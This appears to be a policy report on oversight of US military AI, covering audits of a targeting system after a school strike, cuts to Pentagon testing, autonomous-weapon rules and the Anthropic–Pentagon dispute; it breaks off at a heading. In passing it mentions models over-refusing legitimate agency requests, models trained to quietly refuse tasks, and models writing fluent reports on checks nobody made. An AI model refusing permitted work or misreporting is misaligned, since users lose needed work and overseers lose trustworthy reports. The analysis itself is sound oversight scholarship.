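People's reasons for a decision are hard to inspect too. A colonel interviewed months after a strike may have forgotten why he approved it, or may be protecting a friend, and investigators can't put him back in the same situation with the same information to see whether he would approve it again. They can come very close to doing this with software, because a system can record every input and output and engineers can run it again on the same data. Testers can also give it thousands of cases overnight.

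For the school in Minab, an auditor could give Maven the data it had on 28 February and see whether it recommended the site again. The auditor could then add the analyst's note from 2019. If the recommendation disappeared, the missing note mattered; if not, the software had a fault of its own. The auditor could also run this test across the whole target list to look for other schools. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the auditor might need to repeat each test 100 times and count the results. Lawyers and inspectors often need to know only what would have changed the model's output, and these tests could show that without fully explaining how the model works.

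Auditors could also measure how well human reviewers catch wrong targets. In an exercise, they could plant 200 wrong targets among several thousand correct ones. Human approval would be a meaningful safeguard if the reviewers rejected 180 of them, but not if they rejected only 20. Such a test would be much harder to arrange for a targeting staff working from paper files and conversations.

All this depends on access, and no single organisation can grant it.

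| What auditors would need | Why | Who is likely to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact version of the model and its settings | A later version might behave differently | Supplier and military |
| The data as it stood at the time | Later corrections would hide the original error | Military and intelligence agencies |
| A record of what operators saw and did, and how long they took | It would help to distinguish real approval from nominal approval | Military command |
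| What the strike actually hit | Nobody can count errors without it | Military, intelligence agencies and outside investigators |
| The training data, or a reliable description of it | Test cases may have been in the training set | Supplier |
| Secure computers and cleared technical staff | The tests would have to run on classified material | Executive branch |

The detailed targeting records and copies of old models and data that an auditor asks for may not exist unless the contract requires keeping them. Lewis says militaries don't get features that would prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them. Suppliers will want to protect trade secrets, and commanders will worry that targeting records could leak. Keeping old models and data also takes money and has to begin before anything goes wrong.

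With such access, auditors could learn a lot about an opaque model. Secrecy is the harder of Deeks's two black boxes to open, because a government can choose to keep it closed. Any legislator could understand most of the errors reported at Minab, such as an outdated database entry and a note that never reached the database. Nine months later, Congress and the public knew about them mainly from journalists' anonymous sources.

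## How well do American institutions supervise military AI today?

The Pentagon employs people to check its AI, and many of them can read files that few legislators ever see. Several of them should check a system between the award of its contract and its use on the battlefield.

| Step | Who checks | Under what rule |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Contracting officials and programme managers | Federal acquisition regulations, or an agreement outside them |
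| Approval, for autonomous weapons | Two civilian under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Directive 3000.09 |
| Testing | The services' own testers, with an independent test office overseeing major programmes | Federal law |
| Responsible use | The Pentagon's chief AI office and AI leads in each service | Ethical principles and internal guidance |
| Operations | Commanders and military lawyers | The law of war and rules of engagement |
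| Audit | The inspector general, the Government Accountability Office and congressional committees | Federal law |

Few systems go through every check. A model that summarises intelligence is not a weapon, so it does not go through the second step, and the independent test office may never look at it. When a check does apply, the office responsible may have too few people to do it properly.

### Buying the system

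The best time to secure the records and data that auditors will need is before a contract is awarded, when the supplier has most reason to accept conditions. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an April audit by the Government Accountability Office, shows that agencies acquire AI in several ways. Some agencies awarded new contracts to get AI for a particular job. In other cases, a company offered AI that the agency had not specified, which can leave testers with no agreed standard to measure it against. Agencies also developed some of their more advanced AI through agreements that federal acquisition regulations do not govern.

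Officials told the auditors that they had trouble finding experts, protecting the government's rights to data, and arranging early testing and continuous evaluation. The Pentagon and three other agencies were not systematically recording which contract terms had worked, and all four agreed to change their policies.

Outsiders can't easily tell what the Pentagon has bought. Most federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses, but the Pentagon is exempt. GAO had to use a classified list of more than 200 AI-related activities to choose four Pentagon systems for close study.

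### Directive 3000.09

Autonomous weapons need additional approval. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023, requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second review takes place before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. The under secretaries are all Senate-confirmed civilians, and any one of the three reviewers can stop the weapon.

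The reviewers look at the design, the test results and the plans for training operators. If the weapon cannot keep an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask for instructions. A substantial change to its algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. On paper, this covers updates that make an old review worthless, but someone has to decide which changes are substantial.

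The review does not apply if an operator selects the targets, or if people are supervising a system that defends a ship or a base against a sudden attack. These exemptions are sensible for older systems, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Because the directive covers only weapons, the Maven Smart System would not need the review either. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

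In international talks on autonomous weapons, American diplomats have defended leaving the directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", without a precise definition. They argue that no single level of judgment suits every weapon, and that people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when and where to use a weapon without controlling it by hand. This is reasonable, since a missile-defence gun that waited for approval of each shot would be too slow to be useful.

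Yet the phrase gives reviewers little to enforce. It doesn't specify how long an operator should have to decide, what information the operator must see, or how often the system may be wrong. Two reviewers could apply it in good faith to the same weapon and reach opposite conclusions, and a legislator would have no clear standard for judging whether the Pentagon had broken its own rule.

The directive is also only an internal policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote. The 2023 version was still in force in mid-2026, when the Arms Control Association described a Senate proposal to put its review process into law. The Pentagon's January AI strategy had already given officials the power to waive requirements that are not in statute, such as this review.

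Congress has made the process somewhat more visible to itself. Recent defence laws require the Pentagon to notify the defence committees when it changes the directive or grants a waiver, and to report to them each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The committees can therefore count approvals, but they would need to know how well a weapon performed in tests to judge whether approving it was wise.

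### The operational test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to evaluate their own weapons. The services still run the tests, but the office approves the test plans for major programmes, watches the trials and writes its own assessment. Its civilian director reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. Realistic trials showed their value in 1985, when Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, a computer-guided anti-aircraft gun, after tests found that it was little better than the weapons it would replace. The army had spent about $1.8 billion on it.

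On 27 May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Of the 126, 106 were filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that Hegseth also ended contractor support within seven days and abolished all but one of the office's senior executive posts. The number of authorised posts had risen to 45 by September 2025.

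GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, shows that the recovery was uneven. The unit that assesses cyber security went from ten posts to five, then back to nine. The unit for land forces fell from 19 to four and had only five by January 2026. Hegseth's reorganisation also eliminated a directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Defense News. GAO studied weapons oversight in general, so its report does not show how many AI specialists left.

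The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after ranging between 237 and 266 for four years. The staff cuts explain only part of the drop. Some programmes had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed its attention. The remaining staff still have more to do. There were about two programmes for each authorised civilian post before the cuts (265 ÷ 126 ≈ 2.1) and nearly four afterwards (173 ÷ 45 ≈ 3.8). These ratios leave out military staff, but the officials who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had taken on more work, some of it in unfamiliar fields.

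Staff also had trouble accessing the office's test data for about two months. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research contractor, keeps much of that data, and work on its contract had stopped. The office also lost some of the secure rooms in which it handled classified programmes. Assessors of a secret AI system would need both the right expertise and such a room.

The office pays least attention to fast-track programmes. The "middle tier of acquisition" lets the services skip many of the usual steps so that they can build a prototype or field a new weapon within about five years. In February 2026 the office was overseeing just 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. The office's formal mandate does not cover the fast track, and staff told GAO they feared that the services might choose this route to avoid testing.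 Much military AI can avoid the office's oversight in a similar way, because in March 2025 Hegseth made a separate software pathway the preferred way to buy software. Programmes on that pathway do not normally count as major programmes, which the office must oversee by law.

Defense News points out that GAO found a risk, not a confirmed case, of a faulty weapon reaching troops. That is only mildly reassuring, because GAO was worried about "undocumented shortfalls" and the office that would have documented them has lost most of its staff. But the audit did not examine individual weapons, and a smaller office may still catch the worst faults in the programmes it watches.

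### Is speed worth the risk?

In his memo, Hegseth estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year and described the eliminated functions as redundant or not required by law. He made a broader argument in November 2025, when he announced an overhaul of how the Pentagon buys weapons. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said. Soldiers may die if a useful weapon arrives late, as well as if a bad one is fielded too soon.

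He is right that delay can get people killed. During the war in Iraq, American troops died in lightly armoured vehicles while the Pentagon was slow to order ones that could withstand roadside bombs. Whether testing is worth the delay depends on how likely it is to find a problem.

Suppose a new defence against drones would save ten lives a month, and a full test would delay it by six months. Fielding it at once would save 60 lives if it works, but it might have a hidden flaw that would kill 400 people before anyone fixed it. If the chance of the flaw is 1 in 20, skipping the test would save an expected 57 lives and lose 20, so the Pentagon should field the system at once. If the chance is 1 in 5, it would save an expected 48 lives and lose 80, so the Pentagon should test first. As this invented example shows, anyone arguing for speed needs evidence about hidden flaws, and much of that evidence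 comes from testing.

Hegseth's argument is stronger for software than for ships, since engineers can repair software within days and soldiers often find faults that testers missed. On that view, the Pentagon should field AI early and learn from its use. This works only if someone monitors the system in service, records its failures and has the authority to withdraw it. An administration that wanted less testing beforehand would therefore need more people to do this work.

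The Pentagon has been cautious about changing how it tests weapons. In December 2025 GAO recommended 13 revisions to Pentagon policies, including involving testers in a programme's planning and running repeated rounds of tests with virtual copies of the weapon. These methods could make testing faster and better. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

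### The responsible-AI office

The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and applies them under the name "Responsible AI". A division of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads this work, while the services and defence agencies do most of it. In GAO's report *Artificial Intelligence* (14 October 2026), officials say the division's task is to speed up AI adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, and to remove policy barriers. The division's parent office leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI, so the division lacks the independence of the operational test office.

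The Pentagon's AI oversight office is very small. It had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). The Pentagon was reporting 378 uses of AI at the time. Officials told GAO that the office was unlikely to fill the vacancies while it was restructuring.

Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) summarises GAO's other findings. The council that brings together the people working on Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during those months that the council could have helped with. The council still has no charter, so nothing obliges it to keep meeting. By April 2026 the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in a 2022 plan. The department accepted GAO's recommendations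 to write a charter and deal with the staff shortage.

GAO also asked ten military services, agencies and commands about one AI system each. Nine had set up an oversight body in their guidance or taken steps towards one. The answers about the systems themselves were more worrying, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). In four cases, respondents identified no requirements that matched the department's Responsible AI tenets. In three, they weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output, even though fielding a system early depends on such monitoring.

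The ten cases do not represent all 378 uses, but some of the difficulties are probably not unusual. The Marine Corps said the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much of the most sensitive AI runs. The Air Force said it had too little information about the data and algorithms behind suppliers' models. Secrecy and opacity, the two halves of the double black box, therefore hindered the Pentagon's own staff.

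The chief AI office has also lost rank. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* describes a 2021 memo meant to create an "empowered" officer, who reported directly to the deputy secretary. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the office under the under secretary for research and engineering. Andrew Mapes, an official there, says in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change has made AI more prominent and let the office concentrate on delivering tools to the armed forces. He may well be right about delivery, but an official who wants to delay a system now has to persuade an under secretary whose job includes getting technology out quickly.

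The meaning of "responsible" has also changed. According to GAO, the January 2026 strategy "clarified" that Responsible AI means using models free of suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over such limits. A defence secretary is entitled to set this policy, but a rule about what the military may do with a model doesn't establish whether the model works.

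### Checks on a system in use

Once a system is in service, most of the people who check it day to day are in the military. Commanders decide, within their orders, how to use it, and their lawyers advise on whether strikes are lawful. Targeting software is subject to much the same checks as any other source of intelligence, unless a command has written additional rules.

Civilians have fewer people to examine what happens afterwards. In 2025 the Pentagon moved to close offices set up under President Biden to reduce civilian casualties and learn from them. President Trump also dismissed the department's inspector general in January 2025, along with those of many other agencies. The inspector general's staff can still investigate AI programmes. In a November 2024 evaluation, they asked the department's chief AI office to respond to several recommendations. The office neither agreed nor disagreed,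 but the evaluation did lead it to produce an implementation plan that the department's own strategy required.

### What the Senate bill would change

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA would ban AI from nuclear launch decisions and turn several of these internal policies into law. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds features an inspector could check for. The Arms Control Association reports that human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The system would need fail-safe mechanisms for returning to manual control and would have to give operators enough data to monitor it. The Pentagon would have to design and use such systems so that commanders and operators keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force.

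Another provision would require records of the data and logic used to select targets. If the final law applied it to decision-support software as well as to weapons, auditors would have much of what they need to reconstruct a strike like the one on the school in Minab. The bill would also create a repository of incidents, including failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than disasters and let investigators learn before anyone dies. But people report their own mistakes only if they think the reports will be used and that they won't be punished for being honest.

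The bill would write the directive's senior review into law, so a defence secretary could no longer abolish it with a memo. It would also make the operational test office responsible for checking that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. Yet the Pentagon's budget request for the coming year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Unless Congress restores the money, the new duty would go to people who are already overworked.

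None of this would stop the military from adopting AI. The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies and proposed a new command for robotics and autonomous systems. The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, most of which was based on a bill from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. This bipartisan agreement suggests that requirements for records and off switches divide Congress less than the war in which American forces have been using AI.

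The House's draft of the defense spending bill did not strengthen the rules on human control. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House approved its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats opposed it because of the Iran war, and Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version a week earlier for the same reason. The House had also tied its bill to a contested measure on voter identification. Disputes unrelated to AI were therefore holding up the AI provisions.

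By early December none of them was law. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that on 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a first step towards combining the NDAA with a bill to keep the government open after 11 December. Thune said negotiators had made enough progress on the NDAA for it to pass. The final text was not yet public, so it was unclear whether the Senate's rules on AI had survived.

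Until Congress passes a new act, older ones apply. The fiscal 2026 NDAA, which President Trump signed in December 2025, ordered the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a common framework for assessing AI models. The act did not require anything as specific as the Senate's target records or off switches. Congress still relies on the Pentagon's own policies for those.

### Can Congress keep up?

Congress often learns about a problem long after it could have prevented it. Hegseth cut the test office in May 2025, and GAO published its findings 13 months later, a month after briefing committee staff. Senators asked for the report on Responsible AI in 2024, and when it appeared in October 2026, its staffing figures were eight months old. Careful audits take time, but a supplier may replace an AI model two or three times before the auditors finish.

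The Pentagon has also missed a deadline set by Congress. Its test office was told to explain within 60 days of the fiscal 2026 appropriations law how the reorganisation had affected its work, but had not done so by May 2026, according to Defense News. More generally, the law forbids the defence secretary to shrink the civilian workforce without an appropriate analysis of the effects. Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* reports that GAO found the department had no plan to review the effects of its cuts. Without a Pentagon review, Congress has to wait for someone else to study those effects.

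Informal contact between Congress and the Pentagon has also become harder. In October 2025, Hegseth told Pentagon staff to go through the department's legislative affairs office before dealing with Congress. The next month, both Republicans and Democrats on the Senate Armed Services Committee publicly complained that the Pentagon's policy office would not answer their questions. The head of that office is one of the reviewers who must approve autonomous weapons. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon.

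Congress can punish the Pentagon for withholding information. In the fiscal 2026 NDAA, it held back a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until the Pentagon handed over several overdue reports and unedited video of its strikes on boats it accused of smuggling drugs. This penalized delay, much as Feaver recommends. Such penalties work only if Congress knows what it is missing, as it did with the video.

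AI may also change the reports that Congress does receive. Since December 2025 the Pentagon has offered its staff commercial language models through a platform called GenAI.mil, which it has promoted for research and preparing documents. Drafting reports to Congress is an obvious use. This could help a short-staffed office meet its deadlines, and a draft based on good records might be clearer than what officials write now.

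A mandatory report conveys information, but it also forces someone in the Pentagon to find out the answer, and sometimes to discover that nobody knows it. That second benefit could be lost if a language model drafts the report, because a model can write a fluent account of how a system performed even when no one has checked. If an overworked official approves the draft and an equally overworked committee aide asks another model to summarise it, the report may meet the legal requirement without any person having thought hard about it. Requiring an official to sign the report would not prevent this, just as requiring someone to approve a target does not guarantee that they have examined it. Committee staff would need the documents behind the report and an official who could answer questions about them.

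In October, the ranking members of two House committees requested a closed briefing on the president's use of AI, including the rules for keeping documents, the contracts with suppliers and the cybersecurity safeguards (Wilkinson 2026, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). The main checks on military AI are inside the Pentagon, and none of them was designed for a president who consults a chatbot before ordering an attack. If no one keeps a record of the president's questions and the chatbot's answers, Congress might never find out what influenced the decision.

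Ranking members lead the minority party on a committee, so they can ask for a briefing but usually cannot compel one. Democrats, now the minority in the House, won a majority in November 2026, and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, is expected to become speaker on 3 January. Democratic chairs will then decide which hearings to hold and will be able to issue subpoenas. Scrutiny may well increase, since the political scientists Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler found in *Investigating the President* (2016) that the House investigates more when the president belongs to the other party.

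A House subpoena doesn't guarantee an answer. After Democrats last took the House, in 2018, they spent about two years in court before President Trump's former White House counsel, Don McGahn, agreed to testify. The new House majority also can't make law without the Senate and the president's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. It will have more influence over spending, because the Pentagon can't spend money the House refuses to approve. Democrats could use that influence to demand the Minab findings or more staff for the test office, but they will also want to use it to limit the war with Iran, and they may have to choose which to pursue.

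## Should AI companies be able to limit military use of their models?

A company can refuse to sell the Pentagon something it wants, just as Congress can refuse to pay for it. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude unless it accepted two conditions, and the government responded by barring the company from military work. Judges have been deciding whether this was lawful. The dispute also raises the question of whether a private company should have any say in how a military under civilian control uses its product.

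### From contract talks to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic gave military users more freedom than ordinary customers, for example by allowing offensive cyber operations, but its terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

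In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Another disagreement concerned the American operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, apparently this one. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that this made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,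 told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If he refused, Hegseth would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

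Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. A day later Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

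### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two laws that let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers, one from 2010 and one from 2018. Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can review decisions under the 2018 law, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in San Francisco | Suspended the president's order, the ban on contractors' dealings and the designation under the 2010 law |
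| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law |
| 27 August | District court in San Francisco | Ruled against all three measures it had suspended |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation under the 2018 law, by 2 votes to 1 |

The March injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. Judge Rita Lin wrote that if officials had real security concerns, they "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The appeals judges gave more weight to the war with Iran. They weighed one company's financial losses against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI in wartime, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

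In August Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no fair hearing beforehand. The whole justification for the designation was a four-page memo by Michael. The 2010 law concerns sabotage by an adversary, and it required Hegseth to conclude that no milder measure would work and to explain his decision to congressional committees. He wrote to the committees but did not say which milder measures he had considered.

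The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law. But the majority read the 2018 law more broadly, to cover anyone who might manipulate a product so that it fails to do what the Pentagon needs, whatever their motive. It also disagreed with Lin about the government's motive, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law was aimed at deliberate subversion and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

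On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's judgment blocks the wider federal ban and the ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic, though Axios, in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal.

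### The government's case

In a democracy, the law limits what the armed forces may do, and within the law elected officials, including the president, and the chain of command decide. The terms of an unelected supplier such as Anthropic add limits that no legislature has passed and voters cannot repeal. The D.C. Circuit majority held that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

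The argument doesn't depend on the Pentagon wanting to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. In February, a Pentagon spokesman quoted by WFMD, a Maryland radio station, denied that the Pentagon had any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. Even so, it did not accept the two exceptions. A government can reasonably accept a limit from Congress and reject the same limit from a supplier, because accepting it from a supplier concedes that suppliers may set such limits.

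Contract terms are also open to interpretation. Officers and a company's lawyers could easily disagree, perhaps in the middle of an operation, about how much surveillance counts as "mass" or how much human involvement keeps a weapon from being autonomous. Michael said in court papers that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception. Under that arrangement, the company's executives would be helping to decide whether an operation went ahead, even if they always said yes.

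A model might also refuse to work. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously the prospect that "overly constrained" models would shut down and cause operations to fail. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

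### Anthropic's case

Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On this view, Anthropic was only declining to sell something, as any business may, and was not trying to command the military. A manufacturer might likewise refuse to certify its lorry engine for use in aircraft.

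The two exceptions rest on different arguments. Amodei said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. Tests could support or refute this claim about competence, and better models might make it obsolete. A developer also usually knows more than its customers about how its model fails, so the Pentagon had good reason to listen.

On surveillance, Anthropic also worried about mistakes, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But it mainly argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. That is a judgment about how a democracy should use AI that works as intended, and an AI company has no special authority to make it. The company can still refuse to take part, as a citizen might, but others have less reason to defer to it on this question than when it warns that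 its model might make mistakes.

The undisputed facts in Lin's order weaken the charge that Anthropic wanted a veto over operations. The company could not see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, and it could not alter or shut down a model it had delivered. Only the contract forbade the two uses. If the Pentagon had broken the contract, Anthropic would have had to find out before it could complain, sue or decline to renew.

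The D.C. Circuit majority replied that Anthropic trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using models "trapped in amber". This is a fair point about the long run, since an army that stops updating its models will fall behind, but it does little to support the fear that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a battle. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies also test each new version before approving it, though these tests cannot cover every situation.

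Refusing to sell amounts to a veto mainly when the customer can't buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. If that is true, Anthropic could stop the Pentagon from using Claude in certain ways, but not from doing the same things with another model. If only one company had a model good enough for a vital task, it would come close to deciding what the armed forces could do by refusing to sell. The government would then have a stronger case for forcing the company to supply the model, perhaps under the Defense Production Act.

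### Which side do the theories support?

Most theories of civilian control support letting the government decide. Peter Feaver's principle that civilians have the right to be wrong would let an elected government use a model its maker thinks isn't ready. Samuel Huntington wanted civilians to set policy and officers to run operations, which leaves no place for a supplier's rules about weapons. Michael Desch would judge civilian control by whose preferences prevailed, and in September those were the civilian secretary's.

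The same theories give the government less support on whether it should have punished Anthropic. In Feaver's terms, a company shirks if it accepts "any lawful use" and then quietly trains its next model to refuse, but not if it openly refuses a task before taking it on. The designation penalised open refusal, so other suppliers may keep their doubts to themselves. The Pentagon would then learn less about the weaknesses of what it buys, just as it learns less when officers fear that bringing bad news will hurt their careers.

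Eliot Cohen's "unequal dialogue" describes the private negotiations fairly well. Michael and Amodei argued frankly and exchanged drafts, and the Pentagon could end the talks by choosing another supplier. President Truman dismissed General MacArthur for taking a similar argument to the public, but MacArthur was a serving officer, while a company is not under military discipline and has a right to criticise the government that employs it.

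Morris Janowitz's view gives Anthropic a little support. He wanted the armed forces to absorb civilian values, and a model trained by a civilian company may carry some of those values into the military. However, one company's values are not those of society as a whole. If the Pentagon chose its suppliers partly for their politics, that would be as much of a problem on Janowitz's view as on Huntington's.

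Congress could have settled much of the dispute, but it had set few rules on either exception. No statute bans autonomous weapons, and a defense secretary can rewrite the Pentagon's directive on them. The Constitution and several statutes restrict the government's power to intercept Americans' communications, but federal agencies have bought Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant. With so few legal limits, "any lawful use" leaves most of the decision to the executive, and Anthropic's terms would have given part of it to a company. A statute would address both the government's complaint that nobody elected Anthropic and Anthropic's complaint that the law is out of date.

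### What other suppliers accepted

*Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026) notes that OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon late on 27 February, hours after Trump's order. OpenAI said it had accepted use for all lawful purposes, but that the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. Its published account defined these limits largely by reference to existing law and Pentagon policy. If that is right, the limits added little to "any lawful use", except perhaps to preserve today's rules if the government later relaxed them.

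OpenAI also said it would run its models in the cloud with its own safety software. This could give it more influence over their daily use than Anthropic had, since Anthropic lost control of each model on delivery. In a leaked message to his staff, Amodei called these arrangements "safety theater", though he had an interest in criticising the rival that had just won the work. The full contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether he was right.

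Even less is known about other companies' terms. The press reported in February that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had accepted the Pentagon's wording for classified work. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns, which is consistent with those reports but doesn't show what the vendors' contracts contain. Legislators would need to read the contracts to know whether the Pentagon had refused terms from Anthropic that it accepted from a competitor.

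### Depending on a supplier

A supplier can unintentionally limit what its customer does. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, whose safeguards were not designed for an agency that studies dangerous diseases. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem after learning of it, but a commander who met a similar refusal in a crisis might not have time to wait for a fix.

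*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* describes five ways a company can influence military decisions without formal authority. A supplier can build its own rules into a model, change the model's behaviour with an update, or gain bargaining power because it might withdraw. It may also be the only one who can explain why a model suppressed an answer. Finally, military staff may come to expect only what the product does well. If a planning model drafts detailed air campaigns but only vague plans for a blockade, officers may gradually stop asking about blockades.

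A supplier's power was clear in 2022, when Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. He said he did not want his company to be complicit in a major act of war. Ukraine's elected leaders wanted the attack and had no comparable network to use instead. Musk was making a decision about a particular operation, and Anthropic denies ever having done that.

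Trump and Hegseth called Anthropic a threat to national security but gave the Pentagon six months to replace Claude, which shows that the Pentagon depends on it. In late March, according to The Washington Post as quoted by The Week, Claude was still "deeply embedded" in military systems and the Pentagon was using it to support the bombing of Iran.

The sovereignty paper proposes to reduce this dependence by making models replaceable. State-owned software would sit between the models and their users. It would send each request to one or more models, put their answers into a common format and check them against the state's own rules. Doubtful cases would go to a person, and only an authorised official could turn a recommendation into action. The system would record which model and version it used and what people changed. Buyers would also ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier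 changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

This would have made the Anthropic dispute much less serious, because the Pentagon could have replaced Claude quickly and had less reason to fear a refusal. But the paper is conceptual, reports no experiments, and leaves out the inner workings of its design as trade secrets. A replacement model would also need thorough testing before anyone could rely on it, so the Pentagon would have to pay to keep at least two models ready.

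State-owned software can block a recommendation that breaks the state's rules, but it cannot recover an option that the model never suggested. A second company's model might suggest that option, unless the two companies had trained their models in much the same way. The design also does more to preserve the state's authority over suppliers than the legislature's authority over the executive. The records would help Congress oversee the executive only if Congress had access to them.

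### Can companies act as a check?

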